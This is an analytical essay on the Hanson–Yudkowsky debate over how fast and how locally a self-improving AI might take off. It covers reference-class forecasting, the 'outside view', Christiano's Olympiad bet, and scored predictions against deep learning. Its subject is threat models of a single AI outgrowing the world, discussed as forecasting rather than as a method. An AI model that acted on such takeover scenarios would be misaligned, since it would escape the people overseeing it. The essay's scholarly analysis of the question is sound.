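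Yudkowsky replied in "True Sources of Disagreement" after trying to work out why he expected large insights to matter so much. His best guess was that they disagreed because Hanson treated minds as black boxes, much like people but cheaper, while he himself thought about what was inside one box. He accepted that untested abstractions often fail. But he thought experience supported Hanson's 1998 model no better than his own model of researchers running on their own chips, and he asked whether Hanson was applying the same standard to both.

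Yudkowsky thought disagreement was likely to persist where accepting the other person's view would mean accepting something that "can't possibly be right". He could not believe that if minds became vastly larger, faster and better designed, the main result would be a shorter doubling time. This explains why he did not change his mind, but it is a poor test of whether he should have, because Hanson found it just as hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead" of the rest.

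Hanson's demand for special evidence is a better test because other people can examine the answer. It is unfair to someone whose good reasons are hard to put into words, but an outsider cannot tell such a person from someone with a strong but mistaken intuition. Hanson's own forecast was unusual enough that he owed the same kind of explanation. Yudkowsky hinted at this when he guessed that most economists would reject both models.

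Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to find a judge. Hanson said that growth specialists were best placed to compare the models and suggested his colleague Garrett Jones, who worked on intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but asked whether Hanson had already influenced Jones. Jones had read Hanson's paper and liked it, but he and Hanson had never discussed Yudkowsky's concepts. Yudkowsky also doubted, reasonably, that any growth economist had learned rules that would hold for nonhuman minds, which left nobody qualified to settle the question.

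Each man could learn something from the other's dissent whether or not he won the debate. If their probabilities are taken as 1% and 10%, the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 3%, which would have been a substantial change for either of them.

### A powerful abstraction in a messy world

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, part of a series on AI forecasting. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing had focused too much on the "very powerful abstraction" of recursive optimization and too little on how such abstractions get messier in the real world. In particular, he found it likely that AI would make substantial progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

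Yudkowsky replied that knowing the world is messy is useful only if a forecaster can infer from it which way to adjust. He admitted a mistake but described it differently. He thought his argument was correct but addressed the wrong subject, because he had concentrated on one interesting way for AI to gain ability and missed a more boring one, using far more computing power. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it cannot hire enough programmers to build its app.

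Ngo answered that messiness does have a predictable direction, since it makes any single abstraction less applicable. He added that the original argument implicitly assumed that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. If that assumption is false, the forecast is wrong even if the reasoning about self-improvement is sound. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had learned to state such assumptions openly.

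Ngo's description is more useful to a forecaster, who cannot know in advance which boring development will come first but can allow for one. Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that he had only ever meant self-improvement as a way for an already capable AI to go much further, not as the way to reach human-level generality. His posts do not fully support this. In December 2008 he described a cascade that could start well below human level, and he thought it less likely that programmers would push an AI all the way to average human ability without much self-improvement.

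### How earlier predictions about AI fared

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared forecasting methods by looking at past forecasts. The earlier research on experts that they collected suggests that people judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. AI forecasters have neither advantage. Of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 gave a date for AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of the dated predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing.

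They also proposed a test for models that extend a pattern without explaining it, which is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would have survived. They applied it to Hanson's growth modes. Climate or geography might have delayed farming, and industry might have begun with the ancient Greeks, or much later if Europe had lacked coal. They concluded that Hanson's model either conflicts with the usual understanding of history or depends heavily on accidents. Moore's law did much better on this test, because they found it hard to imagine a surviving technological civilisation in which computing had not improved exponentially.

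This is a fair challenge to Hanson's dates. It is less damaging to his estimates of the speed-ups, since industry might have sped up growth by about as much whenever it began. The method was presented as new and was meant to locate disagreements rather than to rule models out.

Their five case studies include Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements and judged them true or weakly true 42% of the time, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific claims. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues trusted his model of exponential progress in computing more than his personal judgement, and concluded from all their cases that models do better than expert intuition alone. This supports Hanson's suspicion of private conviction, but it doesn't favour his model over Yudkowsky's.

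The outside view had mixed results. In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, expected ten researchers to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. They were implicitly comparing AI with other problems they had solved. Armstrong and colleagues thought this forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available, because the organisers were leading experts who had often solved hard problems by starting with simple models, but it was badly wrong. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no expertise in AI, compared it with earlier promises about AI and predicted that the field's optimism would fade. He was mostly right, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limits.

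## Which past events count as similar

The Dartmouth organisers and Dreyfus both forecast AI by comparing it with the past. They reached opposite conclusions because the organisers thought of problems they had solved, while Dreyfus thought of promises that AI researchers had failed to keep. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of a single event, we must first put it in a class of events, but that it belongs to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem*, 2014).

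Suppose an event belongs to several classes, C₁, C₂ and so on, and *k*ᵢ of the *n*ᵢ past cases in class Cᵢ had a certain outcome. Each class then gives its own estimate of that outcome's probability, *k*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ, and the frequencies alone don't show which estimate to use.

In the comments on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), a post by the LessWrong contributor taw, a reader gave the example of meeting a bear. A bear is both a land mammal and a carnivorous predator, and most land mammals are harmless, but most carnivorous predators are dangerous. taw joked that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, which makes that class even safer than land mammals. Another reader suggested intersecting the classes to get a smaller and more relevant one. This works for bears, because people have met plenty of large carnivorous mammals. But each added condition leaves fewer cases,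 and there are no past cases of a machine redesigning itself until it outpaced its makers.

### Three classes for self-improving AI

In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky compared three possible reference classes for self-improving AI. The first was Hanson's series of growth transitions. The second was beliefs in a coming new world, which taw had argued always turned out false, so people should dismiss the singularity out of hand. Yudkowsky's own class was huge changes in what does the optimizing.

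| Proposed by | Past cases | Forecast for self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | animal brains, humans, farming, industry | another jump in growth, spread across the economy |
| Yudkowsky | the origin of life, and the change from evolution's designs to human ones | a change so large that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look foolish |
| taw | beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil | no new world |

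Yudkowsky pointed out that people could justify any of these comparisons afterwards. If one AI took off alone, they would say it had resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say the change had resembled the invention of agriculture. If nothing happened, they would say the prediction had resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. He called this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis", a phrase he had already used in a comment on taw's 2009 post. He guessed in that comment that people often reach a belief by intuition, then try to share it by pointing to cases that look similar.

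The three classes are partly compatible because they bear on different questions. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's classes contain only changes that happened, so they cannot be used to estimate how often expected changes fail to happen. Taw's class contains predictions, so it helps in judging whether to believe a prediction, but not in estimating how fast the predicted change would be. Someone could give the singularity a low probability for taw's reason and still use Hanson's doubling time for the case in which it happens.

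The 0% success rate that Taw gave also doesn't justify dismissing the idea. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for someone who knows nothing except the record, gives the next prophecy a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. After a hundred failures, that chance would be about 1%. Hanson gave about the same figure as his upper limit for a sudden takeover by a single AI, and he still thought that risk worth working on. The success rate also depends on which predictions the class includes. The industrial revolution did bring a new world, so the rate would rise if the class included anyone who had expected machines to transform society.

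Yudkowsky's own class is weak evidence for foom. It has only two members, which differ enormously, and neither change happened within weeks. He concluded from it that it would be a mistake to expect things to go on roughly as before. Hanson already agreed, since he expected an economy that doubled every week to month. The class is therefore evidence against taw's view but hardly at all against Hanson's.

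### When to stop arguing

Yudkowsky said he did not want to win at reference class tennis and would rather return to causal reasoning. His main complaint in 2010 was that people used the outside view as a reason to stop listening to further arguments.

Yudkowsky accepted that it is sometimes reasonable to stop at the record of similar past cases. He imagined a researcher with well over a hundred records of the planning fallacy in students' homework, and another 121 cases in which picturing the details made students more optimistic. A new student has finished the last three assignments one or two days early and now promises to finish the next one eight days early. The researcher can predict one day early and ignore the student's reasons why this time will be different. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones.

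The homework records support both a forecast of when the student will finish and the conclusion that listening to the student's reasons would make that forecast worse. Hanson's growth data could support only a forecast about AI. Even if they were good evidence for a doubling time of a week or two, they include no cases in which examining the inside of a self-improving machine made someone's forecast worse. The evidence for ignoring arguments about how the machine works comes from students and Christmas shoppers. This is a strong objection to using the outside view as a reason to stop considering such arguments, but not to the growth forecast itself.

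Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had continued long after June 2008, so he could not see how anyone could say he was trying to halt the conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't do this, but said the June post had, by treating further argument as a sign of pride and a wish to show off. Another commenter defended Hanson, saying that predicting someone's evidence will be weak is different from refusing to hear it. Hanson had the stronger case on this point, given how many of Yudkowsky's posts he had answered in detail.

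Hanson also said that inside and outside views form a continuum. He said outside views use abstractions based on surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views use more internal features and longer chains of inference. He thought the key issue was how well grounded the abstractions were, and he had complained in 2008 that Yudkowsky's were untested.

Yudkowsky asked what followed from Hanson's claim that his abstractions were closer to the surface, and whether it meant Hanson won. He suggested listing the past events as bare facts, without labels such as "singularity", and asking how much could be inferred from them about the future one. He expected the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI to look weak. Hanson preferred to compare the reliability, ambiguity and track record of each abstraction, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving",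 and Yudkowsky had no objection. Both tests are useful, and both are awkward for Yudkowsky as well as Hanson, since the inference from the evolution of brains to a program rewriting itself also looks weak without the word "optimization" to connect them.

A side argument about aliens showed that two people can agree on the past cases and still disagree about the forecast, because one takes an average and the other extends a trend. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was to predict a future contact with aliens from the record of previous contacts. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead extend the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson reasoned in much that way about trade between humans and AIs.

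### What could settle the choice

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this on a mailing list three years before the foom debate. Yudkowsky wrote in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (October 2005) that an outside view needs data that are close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning the cases come from the same process and do not affect one another. He thought there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because it had no such precedents.

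Hanson proposed collecting every case in which someone predicted an event and called it unlike anything before, then counting how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who proposed this set of cases already had an answer in mind. He asked why Hanson had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that one can do statistics on any set of cases. He wrote that the inside view is so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically ...".

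Yudkowsky counts past events as similar when their causes are alike. Judging whether causes are alike requires an inside view, so this standard cannot settle a dispute between people with different causal models. Applied strictly, it also rules out every reference class in the table, including Yudkowsky's, and leaves only the weak inside view. His later test of changed causes also depends on an inside view, so it cannot settle such disputes either.

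In 2009, taw asked whether there was any evidence that the weak inside view does better than chance in the cases for which Yudkowsky recommended it. Taw doubted it, and thought that even a fairly bad outside view was more reliable than the best inside view anyone could realistically expect. Hanson was also sceptical but said he would defer to systematic data. He proposed collecting past controversies, recording what each style of analysis would have predicted, and checking which had been right. Armstrong and colleagues' later study of AI predictions was a modest step towards this. A larger study would help, but someone would still have to decide which past controversies resemble the one about AI.

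The political forecasts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock are a partial substitute. A commenter on the 2010 post thought Yudkowsky was caricaturing the outside view by focusing on homework. The commenter wrote that Tetlock had found that simple linear models generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs, and that experts who relied on one coherent ideology did particularly badly. Someone who understood the Soviet Union's instability could in principle have used that knowledge to predict events, but the experts did not use such insights well enough to improve their forecasts on average.

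Yudkowsky had not yet read Tetlock's book, but he was not surprised that the experts did badly, because he thought their incentives were dreadful. He would be much more surprised if simple models had predicted something like the Soviet collapse, and very suspicious if someone had built those models afterwards. He also knew of work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes showing that crude formulas beat medical experts. But those formulas used the same experts' judgments about parts of the problem as inputs, so he said this was not quite a contest between the outside view and the inside view.

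Yudkowsky was right about Dawes's formulas, which kept the experts' knowledge of the individual factors and replaced only their way of combining them. But Tetlock's result is still a reason for caution about both men's forecasts. Yudkowsky based his largely on one big idea, and so did Hanson, whose theory divides all of history into four growth modes.

Choosing classes in advance would remove some of the temptation that worried Yudkowsky in 2005. Hanson can partly claim to have done this, because he estimated his growth modes in 1998 and did not invent them to win the 2008 debate. But he chose where each mode began after looking at the historical data. Choosing a class early also does not make it relevant to the event being forecast.

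The remaining option is to use several reference classes. Daniel Kahneman recommended this in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), though he was guessing what Bent Flyvbjerg, whom he considered the real expert, would advise. The estimate is probably about right if the classes agree, but the forecaster needs to think more if they disagree, as they do completely for self-improving AI.

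Forecasters who average the answers from several classes can still disagree about how much weight each class should get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Yudkowsky's class implies an 80% chance of a local takeoff, Hanson's 1% and taw's 0%. Equal weights give 27%, while weights of 10%, 60% and 30% give less than 9%. Equal weights are not neutral either, because anyone can split a favourite class in two and count it twice. Averaging is still better than relying on one class, because it keeps the forecaster from treating an outcome as impossible merely because one comparison excludes it.

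Statisticians have made more progress where there are many forecasts to make. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem of predicting many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve the problem of estimating just one. A bank can check its predictions against thousands of loans, but Hanson and Yudkowsky were forecasting something that may happen only once.

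### The proposal to drop "outside view"

By 2021, people who discussed AI were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) recommended abandoning the term. He listed things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. His list of things people called the inside view was just as varied, and one well-known model of AI timelines was on both lists. He felt that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

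Kokotajlo mainly worried that these other methods benefited from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. The experiments on students had not shown that people do better when they reject ideas that sound weird. He wanted forecasters to name the method they were using. Under his definitions, a comparison based on a few loosely similar cases is an "analogy", which fairly describes Hanson's use of farming and industry. Hanson's extrapolation of doubling times would be a trend.

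Kokotajlo opened the post with someone's remark that because nobody has seen an AI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. A reader answered that people who lack precedents may lack good models even more. Kokotajlo replied that models can work in completely new cases, as they did for the first moon landing. But the moon landing relied on well-tested physics, and there was no comparable theory of takeoff.

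Yudkowsky worried that banning the term "outside view" would achieve little, because people would switch to calling their analogies "reference class forecasting". He proposed that a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. This test is useful for a narrow class, such as one student's essays, but works badly for a broad one. The origin of life and human design, for example, are so different that almost anything grouped with them would pass.

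Another commenter thought people still paid too little attention to past cases. For example, some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the same time as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers matched the power of the human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and Nick Bostrom in 1998 had already made the insect comparison about much earlier machines. A forecaster who knew this would have trusted the new comparison less, without needing a theory of insect intelligence.

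In later reviews of the post, one reader called the proposal too absolute and said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their judgment. Another agreed that calling Hanson's growth model an outside view had overstated its strength, but still used "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms, which is close to what Hanson had said in 2010. Kokotajlo stood by his original advice, though he found the milder version, asking people what they meant, very sensible. The milder version seems enough, because the harm comes from treating the label as evidence.

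### Which trend to extend

In late 2021, Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff. Scott Alexander summarised it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be much faster than the current doubling time of about 25 years. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

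Christiano argued that before anyone builds a transformative machine, someone will usually build a slightly worse one that is still very useful. His examples included computers, ships, chess programs and world output. Yudkowsky instead cited nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin, and AlphaGo, which suddenly overtook earlier Go programs. He said the Wrights did not succeed by taking a failed aeroplane design and making its wingspan four times as long.

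Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky thought that a modest change in brains had suddenly produced language, science and spaceships after hundreds of millions of years of ordinary animal progress. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could greatly improve that ability. He argued that AI companies do try to make their products useful, and so would find such easy gains earlier. Yudkowsky agreed that deliberate effort should change the curve of progress somewhat, but saw no reason to conclude that the curve would be smooth.

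Christiano examined the causes behind the comparison instead of answering with another comparison, as Yudkowsky had recommended in 2010. His reply considerably weakens the chimpanzee example, but it does not prove that progress in AI will be gradual, because a company can also miss an easy improvement if nobody has thought of it. Alexander remarked that Yudkowsky kept returning to chimpanzees despite his stated dislike of analogies.

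Forecasting from a trend also requires choosing a reference class, because the quantity being plotted determines which past events count as similar. Matthew Barnett, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, noted that the GPT language models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that one could not tell from perplexity when a model would become useful for particular tasks. Alexander gave the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The trend is steady, but the rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

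Yudkowsky thought that people might find many such smooth lines even after a catastrophe, but that they could not have used them beforehand because nobody would have known which point on a line corresponded to which ability. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in the jobs AI did, the money people paid for it, or any benchmark then in use, and that Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. The challenge was fair, because a forecaster who rejects every available measure is very hard to prove wrong. But Christiano's measures could all rise smoothly and still give little warning of an ability that none of them tracked.

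Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find predictions for the next five years on which they disagreed. This was difficult because both expected fairly steady growth for a while, and Yudkowsky expected it to continue until a sudden disaster. After about three months they settled on a bet about whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, before 2025. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. Alexander had not worked out how the bet was connected to the rest of the argument.

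## How the predictions compare with deep learning

The Olympiad bet was easy to settle because Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote down probabilities beforehand. In the exchange that led to the bet, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Christiano at first gave less than 4%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky had considered this result at least four times as likely as Christiano had, so it provides about two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's.

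The 2008 debate contains hardly any forecasts like this, but Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller claims about how people would build AI. Some of those claims can now be checked against deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data.

### The 2023 review

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn scored seven such claims from the 2013 book. Using one book made it harder to pick only the good or only the bad predictions. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether a follower of Hanson or a follower of Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years.

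A claim can fail this test even if no one has refuted it. Cyc, a huge database of facts that Lenat's team entered by hand, is an example. Anyone who shared Hanson's hopes for Cyc in 2008 would have been much more surprised by what followed than someone who shared Yudkowsky's contempt for it. Yet Cyc still had customers in 2023, and a determined supporter could say that it would eventually succeed.

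The page numbers below are the ones 1a3orn cites.

| Claim | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict of 1a3orn | Main dissent | Position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc is a dead end | Yes; it knows nothing about the real world (228) | No; others will want its knowledge (226) | Yudkowsky | Hanson's error goes well beyond Cyc | Leading systems learn from text and do not need Cyc |
| AI comes before brain emulation | Yes, in an unknown decade (682) | Emulation slightly more likely (26) | Yudkowsky, by a little | None of note | Nobody has emulated a human brain |
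| AIs cannot easily share knowledge | Yes (278–280) | No; designs will converge (339–340) | Hanson | Developers retrain most models from scratch | Models learn from other models' outputs |
| Improvements stay in one project | Yes, with less confidence by 2011 (663) | No, for the same reason (339–340) | Hanson | Yudkowsky meant an AI's changes to itself | Rival laboratories use similar designs |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Yes; a 1996 desktop might be enough (257) | No; hardware drives most successes (497) | Hanson | Algorithms have also improved very quickly | Both matter, and training takes vastly more than a desktop |
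| Human knowledge matters little | Yes; architecture wins (448) | No; accumulated content wins (449) | Unclear | Language models favour Hanson | Models start from human text, then learn partly by trial and error |
| A few insights are enough | Yes, about ten (445) or even one or two (450) | No; thousands of small ones (10) | Depends on the reading | The main designs are very simple | Still in dispute |

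1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. 1a3orn skimmed the parts of the book that seemed unrelated to predictions, and warned that the review may have missed important statements as a result.

### Cyc and brain emulation

Hanson admired Cyc because he agreed with Lenat that machines learned slowly mainly for lack of knowledge. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge even if other designs worked better. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English name in a system with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the system could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well. He thought Cyc might still be able to count but would have no knowledge of engineers or apples.

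Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. By 2011, Hanson had acknowledged that it might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind or format.

One reader of the review thought this failure should count for much more, because a general training method with a lot of computing power should not have worked if intelligence required people to build up many separate skills and stores of knowledge. I think this is about half right. Hanson was right that capable machines would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong about how they would get it. A language model acquires knowledge by learning to predict text, so nobody has to enter the facts one by one. That mistake matters for the larger debate because he expected an AI project to depend on many specialised suppliers, and a general training method needs fewer of them.

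The outcome on emulation is much weaker evidence about who forecast better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hanson gave AI a 45% chance of arriving before emulation and Yudkowsky gave it 80%. If AI does arrive first, the result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of only about 1.8, which is less than one bit of evidence.

### Sharing knowledge and improvements

The two claims about sharing bear directly on whether a takeoff would be local, because easy copying shrinks a leader's advantage.

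Yudkowsky gave two reasons for expecting copying between AIs to be difficult. First, the AI projects he saw at conferences had such different designs that he could hardly imagine them exchanging even simple facts. Second, even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts. If each saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on what it saw, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He expected the difficulty to grow as AIs became more sophisticated, possibly until after a takeoff had begun.

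Hanson thought the variety of designs was just a sign of a young field. He wrote that new technologies usually start in many styles and then converge on one that later looks obvious. His examples of abandoned styles included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes.

AI designs did converge. By 2023 most leading systems were neural networks, and a large share of them used one design, the transformer. Developers also reuse what networks have learned. They apply the internal representations of a network someone else trained on text or photographs to a new task, or adapt a language model to handle images. 1a3orn adds that people can average the weights, or internal numbers, of two versions of an image generator and get a sensible mixture of both.

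Several readers disputed this verdict. One was surprised that 1a3orn had not given the point to Yudkowsky, since two language models had no practical way to improve each other by exchanging internal representations. Another said that developers mostly throw old models away and train new ones from scratch, and that this would have surprised a follower of Hanson.

A third reader answered that averaging also works for language models and for other kinds of image model, as long as the models share starting weights and early training. The first reader thought this condition ruled out most pairs of large language models. 1a3orn suggested that developers had little reason to combine language models trained on much the same text, and expected more transfer over the next two or three years.

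Much of the transfer since then has been through text. Hobbyists were training small models on GPT-4's answers in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models, based on other companies' networks, that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. Training on outputs works even when the two networks have nothing in common internally. Yudkowsky was therefore largely right about the contents of separately trained networks, but Hanson was right about what matters for a local takeoff, because a rival can copy some of a leader's abilities by using its product.

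On the related claim about improvements, 1a3orn argues that a better transformer would help with speech, text and images, and that AI work now builds on other work so easily that many people worried about AI want to keep research secret. One reader thought this misread Yudkowsky. His passage is about an AI that changes its own source code and then tries to sell the change to an AI "written on different source code", not about human researchers who publish a better training method.

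Yudkowsky's prediction depended on AI projects having incompatible designs, but their designs became much more alike. A company might still keep a self-improving AI's discoveries to itself through secrecy. That would be a better argument for a local takeoff today than incompatible designs.

### Computing power and algorithms

Yudkowsky was more consistent about computing power than about almost anything else in the book. He ranked the quality of minds first in importance, their size and speed second, and their number third. He expected better algorithms to bring most of the gains in an intelligence explosion, and thought they explained most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He roughly estimated that a mind about as clever as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996.

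Hanson discussed the subject less. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". He thought new architectures deserved only a little credit for recent successes.

This is a good description of how the deep learning boom began. AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually credited with starting it in 2012, was important mainly because it ran on graphics processors, which could train a much larger network within a week. By 1a3orn's figures, the computing power used in the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. The extra power was nearly always important to the better results.

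But 1a3orn goes too far in saying that algorithms without huge computing power have achieved approximately nothing. One reader suggested that if modern AI chips had been sent back to 2008, researchers might have invented transformers a little sooner. With the papers on transformers instead, the reader argued, they would have got a long way on the computers they had, and would have had a reason to buy more. Another reader remembered estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that algorithms were improving considerably faster than computing power was growing.

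Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. This is equivalent to a gain of about 2.8 times a year from better algorithms, compared with 4 times a year from computing power that doubles every six months. At these rates, over eight years, algorithms would multiply what a system could do with given hardware about 4,000-fold, while computing power would grow about 65,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing power would account for 57% of the combined gain and algorithms for 43%.

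Hanson gave new architectures too little credit, since a 4,000-fold gain is large. Yudkowsky made a bigger mistake, because he did not think large amounts of computing power were necessary. Progress in algorithms is also hard to separate from progress in computing power. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, and some algorithms show most of their advantage only in large networks, so a team in a basement would have trouble finding them.

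Another reader defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing the computing power needed to find a mind from the computing power needed to run one. Training a language model takes a lot of computing power, but a laptop can run a fairly good one afterwards. 1a3orn replied that the models small enough for a laptop in 2023 were much worse than the best ones and did not keep learning. Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind on a computer at least fifteen years older than those laptops.

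In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that recent results had needed so much computing power mainly because of the researchers' cognitive limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right in principle, since nobody has shown that a 1996 desktop couldn't run a clever enough program. But he was forecasting what people would build, and the people building AI have those limitations, so a forecast should account for computing power if it can make up for missing insight.

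### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a new AI would need from human civilisation. In their 2011 debate, Hanson imagined some humans with a better brain design, left alone in a forest. He thought ordinary humans would still outcompete them because of what our societies have accumulated. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans had outcompeted animals that had millions of years' more practice, through a better architecture.

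In October 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Yudkowsky writes in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program started without human games or handcrafted features. It played against itself, used the results to improve its choice of moves, and was better than any human after three days. It was also simpler than earlier versions of AlphaGo, with one network to suggest moves and evaluate positions instead of two separate ones. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and was the strongest version yet.

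Yudkowsky thought this favoured his side of the debate in three ways. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. A single laboratory had pulled ahead without buying components from a large market of specialised firms, which he understood Hanson to think necessary. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Nothing had improved itself recursively as he had described in 2008, so he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

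Yudkowsky also reported that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, and wrote that reality had turned out to be more extreme than his own position. His theory had not led him to expect AlphaGo's win, but the win is still evidence for his theory over Hanson's if Hanson's theory made it even less likely.

Yudkowsky expected people to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that humans had the same information and still needed centuries to learn to play it. If Hanson's supporters now thought the real world contained facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly, he wanted them to write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

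Hanson replied that he had never denied that one system could make rapid progress in a narrow field. He was asking whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at something. Programs sort lists far faster than people, and linear regression finds patterns that people miss. He praised AlphaGo Zero's makers but considered it one more tool of this kind.

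Hanson thought that architecture matters a lot in a simple tool for a specific job, but that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, where the mass of detail matters more. He suggested looking at the complexity of the broadest systems, such as the human brain. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

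Readers asked Hanson whether he was treating the result as no evidence. He said he was treating it as the difference between having *N* simple general tools and *N* + 1. One reader objected that some tools can do more than others, and that this one had replaced a complicated combination of parts with a single network.

Hanson was right about the limits of the Go result. A Go program has the exact rules and can play any number of games, with a correct result at the end of each one, and very few jobs are like that. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II began by learning from human games. 1a3orn says OpenAI's Dota 2 program did too, but it learned by playing against itself from random starting weights, so it counts as evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

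Language models are much better evidence because they work across many fields, and they favour Hanson. Their developers train them on a large part of everything people have written and carefully choose the mixture, including whether 5% or 15% of it should be computer code. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture section. 1a3orn still left the question open because it was unclear whether language models or programs like AlphaGo Zero would matter more for general intelligence.

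Later systems combine learning from human text with learning by trial and error. To make R1-Zero, released in January 2025, DeepSeek started with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. It then trained the model to solve mathematical and programming problems by trial and error, without first giving the model worked solutions to learn from. Human knowledge supplied the general ability, as Hanson would have expected, and practice then improved it quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers.

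### Simple systems with broad abilities

Yudkowsky made his strongest claim to victory in the 2021 conversation with Ngo. He said Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains, and so had not expected anything like GPT-3. He recalled pointing out to Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and design cars anyway. He said reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 was simpler than even he had expected and generalised more widely.

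1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. In a related argument in the book, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine could not reach roughly human performance in a field such as biological research without a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. That claim is about how broad an AI's abilities would be, not whether its design would be simple.

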